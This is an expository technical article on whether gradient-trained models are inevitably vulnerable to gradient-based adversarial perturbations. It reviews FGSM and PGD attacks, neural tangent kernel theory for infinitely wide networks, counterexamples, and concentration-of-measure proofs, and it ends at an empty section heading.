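# Can every model trained by gradient descent be broken by gradient-based perturbations? The claim and the proofs for infinitely wide networks

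## Gradient training, adversarial examples and infinitely wide networks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. An attacker with full access to the model usually finds the change by computing gradients, the derivatives that show how to adjust each number in the input to increase the model's error most. Training nearly all modern models also relies on gradients, so it is natural to suspect that this way of training causes the weakness. The broadest version of this suspicion, the universal claim, is that gradient-based perturbations can break every parametric model trained by gradient descent.

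Experiments cannot settle a claim about every model. A proof might, but it needs a description of the function that training produces, and nobody has a usable one for an ordinary neural network. The exception theorists use most is the infinitely wide network. When the number of neurons in each layer grows without bound, under one choice of scaling, the trained network has an exact formula. The training labels enter this formula linearly, so it also helps in studying what happens when someone alters the labels instead of the inputs.

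In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which reported the first adversarial examples for deep networks and gave them that name.

### Two gradients of one function

A parametric model is a function f(x; θ) of fixed form whose behaviour depends on a list of numbers θ, the parameters. A simple example is the linear model f(x; θ) = w·x + b, where θ consists of the weights w and the offset b. A neural network is a parametric model that multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function (often the ReLU, max(0, z)) to every entry of the result, and repeats these steps in each layer. The entries of the intermediate results are called neurons, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width.

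Training needs a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the output for x moves away from the correct answer y. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeats the step

θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L,

with the loss averaged over the training examples and a small learning rate η. The parameter gradient ∇_θ L lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes while the data stay put. If the steps shrink towards zero, the path becomes a smooth curve with dθ/dt = −∇_θ L. This is gradient flow, and most of the theorems use it because differential equations are easier to solve than long chains of steps.

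An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input, so the attack uses the input gradient ∇_x f, or ∇_x L if the attacker works with the loss. For the linear model w·x, the gradient with respect to the weights is x and the gradient with respect to the input is w. Neither gradient is so simple in a deep network, but backpropagation, the standard algorithm for derivatives of layered functions, computes both efficiently.

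### Attacks, norms and budgets

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe the attacker's task as finding the change δ, from a fixed set of allowed changes, that maximises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y). A network's loss is not a concave function of its input, so attackers usually cannot find the exact maximum and approximate it instead.

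The cheapest approximation replaces the loss near x by its tangent plane. On that plane a change δ adds g·δ to the loss, where g = ∇_x L. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the best choice pushes every entry to the limit, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

x_adv = x + ε sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y)).

This is the one-step attack, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced as the fast gradient sign method. The multi-step attack, projected gradient ascent, takes shorter steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient at each new point:

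x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α sign(∇_x L(θ, x^t, y)) ).

The projection Π moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Most papers call this procedure "projected gradient descent", or PGD, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack limited to first derivatives will do much better. Their evidence comes from two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and they acknowledge that there may be isolated points with higher loss that gradient methods do not find.

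The limit on δ is a limit on its norm, a measure of a vector's length. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest entry. A vector of d entries, all of size ε, has ℓ∞ norm ε and ℓ2 norm ε√d, so the ratio between the two norms grows with the number of entries. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best one-step attack moves along the gradient g, with δ = ε g/‖g‖₂, and changes sensitive pixels more than insensitive ones.

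The perturbation budget is the largest change allowed in the chosen norm, and what counts as small varies widely. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 for photographs, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit pixel, and ε = 0.25 for MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1. They defend the larger value by arguing that MNIST pixels amount to "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits. That is reasonable, but changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 7, while the maximum length of an MNIST image is 28.

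A perturbation budget is meaningful only relative to the size of the inputs. Doubling every input and halving the first layer's weights leaves the model's answers unchanged but doubles the length of the perturbation an attacker needs. Theoretical papers scale their inputs differently. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) put their inputs on a sphere of radius √d and count δ as adversarial only if it is much shorter than x. A perturbation of length 1 is then a fraction 1/√d of the input's length. On a sphere of radius 1, also a common choice, a perturbation of length 1 is as long as the input, and every classifier fails trivially because the attacker can subtract each input from itself, and no classifier assigns two labels to the resulting zero vector.

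The usual measure of a classifier's robustness is the robust error, the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the allowed size produces a wrong answer. Regression models output numbers rather than labels, so they need another measure. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) uses the adversarial risk. This is the largest squared difference between the model's output anywhere within distance r of a test point and the true value at that test point, averaged over test points and training sets. When r = 0, it is the ordinary expected squared error.

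### The linearity hypothesis

In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions of their input. Earlier explanations had attributed the vulnerability to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In a linear model whose input x has d numbers, the perturbation ε sign(w) shifts the output w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εad if the weights have average absolute size a. The shift grows in proportion to d, while the ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation stays at ε. For an input of 150,000 numbers, weights of size about 0.01 and a limit of 0.007, the shift is about 10.5. If the attacker chose the signs at random, the contributions would mostly cancel and leave a typical shift of about 0.03, smaller by a factor of √d.

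This argument does not always hold, because a shift of 10.5 changes the predicted class only if the original output is smaller than that in magnitude. If the inputs align well with the weights, w·x also grows in proportion to d, and the attacker changes it by only a small fraction. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation that moves an input to a linear model's decision boundary has length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. For a nonlinear model, the corresponding first-order estimate is |f(x)|/‖∇_x f(x)‖₂, which is accurate as long as the gradient stays roughly constant along the perturbation. In this sense, a model is vulnerable when its outputs are small and its input gradients are large, and a fair part of the theory consists of bounding these two quantities.

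For trained networks, the evidence for the hypothesis is experimental. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rose from 1.6% to 99% under the one-step attack with ε = 0.25. With the same ε, a maxout network, whose neurons each take the maximum of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of attacked MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A one-step attack uses only the tangent plane, so its success suggests that the plane is a fair approximation over that distance.

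*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test that contradicts the strict form of the linearity hypothesis. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. The strict form implies that an image and its one-step adversarial counterpart lie in the same region. In the test they lay in different regions, and the attack direction crossed region boundaries more densely than random directions did. This is consistent with a looser form, in which slopes change at the boundaries but too little to stop a one-step attack from working. Bubeck and colleagues establish this looser form for networks with random weights.

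Goodfellow and colleagues also noted a difference between models that any claim about all models has to account for. A network with a hidden layer and enough neurons can stay constant around each training point while giving different points different outputs, which a linear model cannot do. Gradient descent may or may not find parameters that do this, and nothing in ordinary training requires it to.

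### Infinite width before training

Consider a network with one hidden layer of width m and random weights,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x),

where σ is the nonlinear function and the sum runs over the neurons. At a fixed x the output is a sum of m independent random terms, divided by √m. By the central limit theorem its distribution tends to a bell curve as m grows. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite collection of inputs, and a random function with that property is a Gaussian process. A single two-argument function, the covariance kernel, fixes all its statistics by giving the correlation between the outputs at x and at x′.

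Radford Neal derived this for one hidden layer in 1994, as *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) recounts before extending the correspondence to deeper networks. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved convergence in distribution for deep networks under broad conditions. According to the derivation in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), each layer is exactly Gaussian at any width, given the kernel of the layer before it, because the weights are Gaussian. The kernel itself is random, but its variance shrinks like one over the width. In the limit, each layer's kernel becomes a deterministic function of the previous one, and the network's covariance follows by recursion.

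All this describes a network that has seen no data. It gives the typical size and roughness of the function from which training starts.

### Training with a frozen kernel

Suppose there are n training examples x_1, …, x_n with numerical labels y_1, …, y_n, and the loss is the squared error, (1/2n) Σ_i (f(x_i; θ) − y_i)². Under gradient flow the parameters obey

dθ/dt = −(1/n) Σ_i ∇_θ f(x_i; θ_t) (f(x_i; θ_t) − y_i).

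Write f_t(x) for the output at training time t. By the chain rule its rate of change is the inner product of ∇_θ f(x; θ_t) with dθ/dt, which gives

d f_t(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ_i K_t(x, x_i) (f_t(x_i) − y_i), where K_t(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x; θ_t) · ∇_θ f(x′; θ_t).

K_t is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. The equation is exact at any width. Each training example x_i with remaining error changes the prediction at x, and K_t(x, x_i) determines how strongly. The effect is strong if the same parameters influence the predictions at both inputs. For the linear model, K_t(x, x′) is x·x′ + 1 and never changes. For a network, it depends on θ_t and so changes during training, which makes the equation no easier to solve than the original problem.

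Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel's drift vanishes in an infinite-width limit. The parameters start as standard Gaussians, and every weighted sum is divided by the square root of the preceding layer's width. As the widths grow, the kernel at the start of training tends to a fixed function k, which depends only on the depth, σ and the variance of the initial parameters. It stays at k throughout any training period over which the accumulated error signal remains bounded, a condition that squared loss satisfies. The proof also assumes that σ is Lipschitz (its slope is bounded) and has a bounded second derivative, and it takes the layer widths to infinity one after another. ReLU fails the second-derivative condition, but Jacot and colleagues think that condition is unnecessary and used ReLU in their own experiments. After 200 training steps,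 the kernel of a network of width 10,000 had hardly changed, while at width 500 it had visibly grown.

The kernel can stay fixed while the network still learns because many small changes add up. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, show this for a network with one hidden layer of m neurons. A training step changes each neuron's activation by about 1/√m, which tends to zero as m grows, but the changes align with the output weights closely enough that their sum changes the output by an amount that does not tend to zero. The linearity hypothesis explains adversarial examples in the same way, as small changes to many pixels that add up to a large change in the output.

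With a fixed kernel the equation is linear and has a closed solution. Let X stand for the training inputs, y for the column of labels, K for the n × n matrix with entries k(x_i, x_j), and k(x, X) for the row k(x, x_1), …, k(x, x_n). Assume that the network starts with zero output. On the training inputs the equation reads d f_t(X)/dt = −(1/n) K (f_t(X) − y), so the errors decay exponentially:

y − f_t(X) = exp(−tK/n) y.

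Put these errors back into the equation for an arbitrary x. The rate of change there is (1/n) k(x, X) exp(−tK/n) y, and integrating from 0 to t yields

f_t(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − exp(−tK/n)) y.

The row k(x, X) contains the kernel's measure of similarity between the new input x and each training input. The inverse K⁻¹ keeps training inputs that resemble one another from being counted several times over. The middle factor gives the effect of training time t. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, it equals 1 − exp(−tλ/n), so the network fits label patterns with large eigenvalues earlier than those with small ones. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found leading decay rates of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, which means the network fits the first pattern, nearly a constant function, about 42 times faster than the second.

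As t grows, the exponential term goes to zero, leaving k(x, X) K⁻¹ y. This is the minimum-norm interpolant, the smoothest function, as measured by the kernel's norm, that fits every label exactly. The formula requires K to be invertible. Jacot and colleagues prove that it is when the inputs are distinct points on the unit sphere, σ is not a polynomial and the network has at least one hidden layer. Stopping early gives a smoother function that only partly fits the slowly learned patterns.

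The assumption of zero initial output matters because an ordinary random network starts from a random function f_0, and the term f_0(x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ f_0(X) remains in its output after training. This term is zero on the training inputs but not between them, where an attacker searches. Hou and colleagues remove it by starting two copies of the network from identical weights and taking the scaled difference of their outputs, which is zero until training makes the weights differ.

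Hou and colleagues bound how far the output of a finite-width ReLU network in this scheme can differ from the formula. With high probability, the gap over all training times and all inputs in a bounded region is at most of order m^(−1/12) √(ln m), where m is the smallest layer width. This bound shrinks very slowly with width. Ignoring the logarithm, halving it takes 4,096 times the width. Because the bound is uniform over inputs, a perturbation that pushes the formula's output past zero by more than the gap also changes the sign of the network's output. The bound does not control the input gradient, so an attack computed from the formula could still point in a different direction from one computed from the network.

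Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, derive the first kind of attack. For an input x with correct label c, either +1 or −1, the one-step attack on the infinitely wide network is

x_adv = x − cε sign(∇_x f_t(x)), with ∇_x f_t(x) = ∇_x k(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − exp(−tK/n)) y.

Everything on the right-hand side depends only on the architecture and the training data, so an attacker can compute the perturbation before anyone trains the network and without seeing its weights.

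### The limit in which features move

The kernel is frozen because of the scaling, and other scalings give other limits. Mean-field scaling replaces the factor 1/√m in the one-hidden-layer network above with 1/m and multiplies the learning rate by m. The larger learning rate cancels the factor 1/m in each hidden weight's gradient, so every neuron's activation changes by an amount that does not shrink with width. Training therefore changes the network's features (the activations of its last hidden layer) even at infinite width, and the kernel changes with them. Yang and Hu extend the idea to deep networks with maximal-update scaling, which lets every layer change as much as it can without the activations diverging.

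They also prove a theorem about fully connected networks whose initial weights, multipliers and learning rate all scale as powers of the width. If such a scaling is stable and training changes the function at all, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows kernel gradient descent with a fixed kernel, never both. The theorem assumes stochastic gradient descent, a training time that does not grow with the width, and σ equal to tanh or a smoothed ReLU. Some such condition on σ is necessary, because a linear network that trains only its first layer does both. The default settings of common software lead to the kernel limit, because training with those settings is stable only if the learning rate shrinks to order 1/m.

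A feature-learning limit has no counterpart to the closed formula. In general, the current function is not enough to predict the next training step, which also depends on activations inside the network. Yang and Hu compute these limits exactly by tracking the distribution of activations step by step, but this gives a recursion rather than an expression whose input gradient one can write down and bound.

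*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the dichotomy to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step according to its past gradients. For these optimisers, the alternative to feature learning is a nonlinear version of the kernel regime, to which the formula for f_t does not apply. Ordinary networks also often leave the kernel regime. Tsilivis and Kempe cite several experimental studies in which the kernels of networks of practical shape changed substantially during training with large learning rates.

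## What the universal claim says

Goodfellow and colleagues ended their 2014 paper with a list of observations, including "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* calls gradients "a double-edged sword" because an attacker can use them as readily as a trainer can. This is true of any differentiable model, but the gradient only gives the attacker a direction. The model is fragile only if a short move in that direction is enough to break it.

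To be true or false, the universal claim needs more detail. One way to write it is this:

For every model in a class M trained by gradient descent on data from a distribution D, and for most inputs x, an attacker of type A finds a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that breaks the model.

Someone who asserts the claim has to choose M, D and ε, say what "breaks" means, and describe the attacker.

### Filling in the terms

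The class M includes models trained to resist attack, because adversarial training is also gradient descent. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the model at every step and trains it on the results. Many people who suspect that gradient descent makes models vulnerable probably have only ordinary training in mind. The description of M should also include the loss and the starting weights, which can matter as much as the architecture.

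Theorems need some condition on the data D. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) assumes that every class has a bounded probability density, which excludes data concentrated on a few exact points.

The claim is trivial without a budget ε, because an attacker who can change an image by any amount can turn it into an image of another class. This breaks every model except one that gives the same answer to every input.

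Authors also define "broken" differently. For Shafahi and colleagues, an input x from class c has an adversarial example if the classifier assigns a label other than c to some point within distance ε of x. An input that the classifier already gets wrong meets this definition with no perturbation. Bubeck and colleagues instead ask whether the sign of f(x + δ) differs from the sign of f(x), regardless of the correct label. Neither definition requires that a person would still put the altered input in its original class, so both make sense only for small perturbations.

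Whether a model counts as broken also depends on how its confidence is treated. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow RBF network, whose output fades with distance from a centre. Under the one-step attack with ε = 0.25, it misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. They list RBF networks as resistant, which is right if a low-confidence answer counts as "don't know", but the network fails on more than half of its inputs if robust error is the only measure. They also tried deeper RBF networks, and all those with enough of the quadratic response to resist attack fitted their training data badly under stochastic gradient descent. That is the best support in their paper for a link between being easy to train and being easy to perturb, though they thought better optimisers might remove that link.

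### Existence, search and a single step

The weakest form of the claim is that a harmful perturbation exists somewhere within the budget. A stronger form is that a multi-step gradient attack finds one, and a stronger form still is that a single gradient step does. Any particular attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists.

A harmful perturbation can exist without an attack finding it, but in practice people often ignore this distinction. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* includes the remark that there is "basically exactly one way to generate adversarial examples", namely gradient descent. This may be a fair description of what attackers do, but a model can be flat around an input, giving the attacker no gradient to follow, and still change its answer a short distance away. A failed attack therefore refutes only the claim about that attack. Refuting every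 form of the claim for a given model, data and budget requires a certificate, which is a proof that no harmful perturbation exists within the budget.

The single-step form is false for networks in general. Bubeck and colleagues, who prove it for two-layer networks with random weights, acknowledge this and cite adversarial training experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues. In those experiments, training on one-step attacks cut a maxout network's error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Bubeck and colleagues add that later work broke such networks with several gradient steps, so these networks are counterexamples to the single-step form but not to the multi-step form.

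### Two counterexamples

The constant model f(x; θ) = θ outputs the same number for every input. Suppose that 60% of the training labels are +1 and 40% are −1. Gradient descent on the squared error takes θ to the average label, 0.2, so the classifier always predicts +1. Its input gradient is zero everywhere, and no perturbation changes its prediction. The robust error is therefore 40%, the same as the ordinary error. This model has no adversarial examples under the definition of Bubeck and colleagues, but the misclassified 40% count under the definition of Shafahi and colleagues, even though no perturbation caused those errors.

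The claim needs a condition on accuracy, because no perturbation can change a constant model's output. But some accurate models also resist attack, including some linear ones.

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let every one of the d coordinates of x equal y. The data then consist of two points in {−1, 1}^d, the all-ones vector and its negative, each of length √d. Take the linear classifier f(x) = w·x, start from w = 0, and train it with the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). The gradient with respect to w is

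∇_w L = −y x / (1 + exp(y w·x)).

For both data points, yx is the all-ones vector, so every step adds the same positive number to every weight. After any number of steps, the weights are (c, …, c) for some c > 0, and the classifier labels both points correctly.

The output at x has magnitude cd, and w has length c√d. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary therefore has length

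|f(x)| / ‖w‖₂ = cd / (c√d) = √d,

which is the full length of the input. The attacker has to erase x entirely and then go a little further. Under an ℓ∞ limit he has to change every coordinate by more than 1, which is again its full size. He cannot blame his method either, because for a linear model the gradient gives the shortest route.

An attacker who changes every coordinate by ε shifts this model's output by only a fraction ε, although the linearity hypothesis suggests that the model should be vulnerable. The inputs align perfectly with the weights, so the output is cd and the shift is εcd.

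This robustness depends on the initial weights. Suppose instead that they are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, a common choice, and that the loss is the squared error. Every gradient is still a multiple of the all-ones vector, so training changes w only in that direction and ends when w·x = y. The rest of the initial weight vector, of length about 1, does not change. Now |f(x)| = 1 and ‖w‖₂ is about 1, so a perturbation of length about 1 reaches the boundary, which is only 1/√d of the input's length. For d = 10,000, the sign attack needs to change each coordinate by only about 0.0125. The model is now fragile, although the data, the architecture and the perfect accuracy are the same as before. The attack exploits random noise in the initial weights that the training gradients never affect. A penalty on the length of w would remove this noise and restore the full distance of √d.

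The example does not depend on the dataset having only two points. If we add independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 to every coordinate, a typical input has length about √(2d), and its distance from the boundary of the classifier with equal weights is still about √d, or 71% of the input's length. Gradient descent from zero approaches that classifier when it has enough examples. The example is unrealistic because every coordinate is so strongly correlated with the label, which is not true of photographs. Shafahi and colleagues likewise argue that the data distribution, rather than the number of dimensions, is the main cause of vulnerability.

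### The version that remains

The claim is still worth asking about only when the model is accurate, the data are natural, and the perturbation budget ε is small compared with both the length of the input and the gap between classes. The gap matters because if two inputs from different classes lie within 2ε of each other, some point is within ε of both. Any classifier gives that point one label, so it is wrong for at least one of the two inputs. These failures come from the data, so changing the training method would not prevent them.

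Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this gap for four image datasets. They computed the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, and compared the smallest such distance with the budgets usual in experiments:

| Dataset | Smallest gap, test to training images | Smallest gap, training images | Usual budget ε |
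|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The training gap is about three times the budget for SVHN, about seven times for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 36 times for Restricted ImageNet, a subset of a large photograph collection. The last two rows leave out a few images that were very noisy or appeared twice under different labels. All four gaps exceed 2ε, so overlap between classes does not explain the failures of ordinary networks on these datasets.

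They also prove that a gap of at least 2r guarantees a classifier that is both accurate and robust to perturbations of size r. For two classes, X⁺ and X⁻, the proof uses the function

f(x) = (dist(x, X⁻) − dist(x, X⁺)) / 2r,

where dist is the distance to the nearest member of a class. For x in X⁺ the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f(x) is at least 1. Moving x by some length changes each distance by at most that length, and therefore changes f by at most the length divided by r. A move shorter than r cannot bring f down to zero, and the same argument works for X⁻.

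This theorem suggests that the vulnerability may come from the training rather than the data, but it does not refute the universal claim. The function f uses the distance to every possible member of each class, which a finite training set does not supply, and the proof does not involve gradient descent. The measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Closer pairs may exist among uncollected images, though Yang and colleagues argue that such pairs must be rare if none turned up in the test sets.

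The change needed to alter what people see may also be much smaller than the distance between photographs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo on colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, which are typically about 130 apart in the ℓ2 norm. The researchers computed perturbations of length up to 30 against networks trained to resist attack, and these changed what people reported seeing when shown the images briefly. Random perturbations of length 30 had no effect on people. A classifier that changes its answer under a computed perturbation of length 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between photographs, may therefore be agreeing with people. For the claim to be interesting, the budget has to be too small to change people's answers.

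"Natural data" has no mathematical definition, so a proof has to replace it with something easier to analyze, such as points spread over a sphere or labels with random noise. The more closely a theorem's assumptions resemble photographs or text, the more it contributes to the remaining question.

### Who expects vulnerability by default

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI gives its best guess that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit "all contemporary ML systems solving non-trivial tasks". The claim covers the systems of 2023, not every possible model. FAR.AI gives an example outside the claim's scope, a tic-tac-toe program that searches every line of play, which nobody can exploit. FAR.AI also concedes that the best defences largely stop imperceptible attacks, and bases its pessimism partly on visible changes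 that would not confuse a person.

FAR.AI considers adversaries that can do far more than perturb an input. Its researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This is evidence that skill does not bring robustness, but the opponent won by playing whole games of unusual moves, so the result bears only indirectly on small gradient-based perturbations. FAR.AI gives a 20% probability that people will solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, 45% that they will solve it afterwards and 35% that they never will. By "solved", it means that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe, which is a much weaker requirement than having no adversarial examples.

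Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a different prediction in 2022, about rules for grading plans. He was fairly sure that nobody would find a rule that stays accurate when a capable system searches for the plans the rule rates highest. Picking the best-rated of many plans favours those that the rule overrates, and the effect grows with the number of plans. This argument does not depend on gradients, and it applies equally to human graders and hand-written formulas. It also sets no budget, because the search can go anywhere in the space of plans. The lack of a budget makes the argument easier to believe than the universal claim, but also means it does little to help prove that claim. Turner concluded that designers should avoid systems that search for whatever a grader rates highest, but he did not think alignment was impossible.

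The closest thing to a forecast about gradient descent itself is a 2018 exchange between AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Yudkowsky expected functions learned by gradient descent to contain "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but break the intended labelling. He did not expect anyone to have a competitive form of supervised learning by gradient descent without them by the time people try to build general AI on machine learning. Christiano guessed that classifying every perturbed image correctly takes a larger model and more data than classifying most images correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. Yudkowsky's requirement that the method be competitive excludes the constant model, and probably the linear one too, but he does not specify a budget or method for the attacker, which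 he calls a "powerful intelligence".

Nobody seems to have published the universal claim as a formal conjecture. The closest published statements are about networks before training. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) calls almost all architectures of the time "by design, vulnerable at initialization", based on a proof that the vulnerability of common networks with random weights grows like the square root of the input dimension. In 2020, Daniely and Schacham conjectured that gradient descent on the input finds adversarial examples for random networks with many layers, and proved it for networks whose layers get narrower with depth. Bubeck and colleagues extend their work.

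## Proofs that hold for any classifier, however it was trained

If every classifier for some kind of data has adversarial examples, then every gradient-trained classifier for that data has them too, and the proof doesn't need to analyse gradient descent. From 2018 onwards, several researchers tried to prove the claim this way. Their proofs treat a classifier only as a division of the input space into regions, one for each label.

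### Most points lie near any large set

If the data fill a high-dimensional space evenly and the classifier is wrong on a set of positive size, then most inputs lie near an error. This is because most points in such a space lie near any set of that size.

A sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions illustrates the geometric step. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the surface wrong. By an isoperimetric inequality, those errors are furthest from a random point, on average, when they form a round cap centred on a pole. On an ordinary globe this cap reaches about 11 degrees from the pole, which leaves the equator almost 80 degrees away. In high dimensions nearly all the surface lies close to the equator, because the height of a random point above it is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d. To cover 1% of the surface, the cap must extend down to a height of 2.33/√d. For d = 500 that is about 0.10,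 or 6 degrees above the equator, so a typical point is only about 0.10 away from an error. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tried the argument on data simple enough to analyse completely. Each input is a point with 500 coordinates, drawn with equal probability from one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it came from. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

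They then searched for errors with a multi-step gradient attack that returned the point to its own sphere after every step, so that the correct label could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors an average of 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

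Their theorem explains this. If a classifier has error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√d, where z is the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability μ. At an error rate of one in ten million, about the smallest their test could have detected, the average distance is at most 0.23. To double this limit from 0.10 to about 0.21, the error rate has to fall from 1% to about two in a million.

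Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the errors were about as far from typical inputs as the theorem allows. Training had failed to remove every error, but it had not put the remaining ones much closer to typical inputs than they had to be.

A distance of 0.18 does not by itself show that the network fails. The spheres are 0.3 apart, and even an ideal classifier switches its answer halfway between them, at radius 1.15, which is only 0.15 from every point on the inner sphere. The network's errors are real failures only because they lie on the inner sphere itself.

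The theorem also has no force against a classifier that makes no errors, and in this problem gradient descent can find one. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose neurons square their inputs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

Σ_i α_i z_i² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is right on every point of both spheres exactly when all 500 coefficients α_i lie between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. With a fresh supply of random data throughout training, it reached such a solution. With a training set of one million points, well over half the coefficients ended outside the range, yet 20 million test points again revealed no errors. On a typical input the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small cancel out. An attacker only has to move the point towards the axes where they are too large.

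In another run, they started with every coefficient correct and continued training. The average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. This run is more direct evidence about gradient descent than the theorem is, because training moved the network away from a perfect solution.

### What the different proofs assume

Gilmer and colleagues need data spread uniformly over a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues ask only that no class has a density above V times the uniform density. Suppose that the classifier gives some class at most half of the unit sphere. Then a random input from that class is misclassified, or lies within ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

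1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

In the proof, points with other labels fill at least half the sphere, so all but an exponentially small share of the sphere lies within ε of them. Safe inputs must lie in that small share, where the class can put at most V times the uniform probability. With d = 500, ε = 0.1 and V = 1, at least 95% of inputs are vulnerable. If the class is instead spread over only a twentieth of the sphere, V is 20 and the lower bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

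Unlike the theorem about concentric spheres, this one covers perfect classifiers, because Shafahi and colleagues count a change of label as adversarial even when the new label is correct. If two classes each fill half of a sphere, a perfect classifier's label changes at the equator, and nearly every input is close to the equator.

Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for images, which they treat as points in a cube with every pixel between 0 and 1. An ℓ2 perturbation of fixed length is enough to change the classifier's output, while the diameter of the cube grows like √d. For small ℓ∞ budgets, the bound is nearly vacuous. For example, if a classifier only checks whether one particular pixel exceeds 0.5, the attacker has to change that pixel by 0.25 on average. That change is tiny in ℓ2 length compared with √d, but it requires a large ℓ∞ budget.

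Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues, Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues, and Elvis Dohmatob published related theorems in 2018 and 2019. Fawzi and colleagues assume that a smooth function produces the images from Gaussian random vectors, and their result also covers perfect classifiers. Mahloujifar and colleagues allow any distribution with strong enough concentration of measure, including the uniform distribution on the cube, according to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). Mahloujifar and colleagues require the classifier to mislabel the perturbed input according to that input's own true label, so their theorem applies only to classifiers that already make errors. Dohmatob's theorem is also about imperfect classifiers. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023)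 lists Gaussians and distributions that satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, which implies concentration, as typical data for these proofs.

Nobody has shown that photographs meet any of these conditions. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes a proof that assumes another such condition, a transportation-cost inequality. MNIST may not satisfy the inequality, although the researcher who wrote the proof did see robustness on MNIST drop suddenly as the perturbation budget grew.

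### Real images are not spread out

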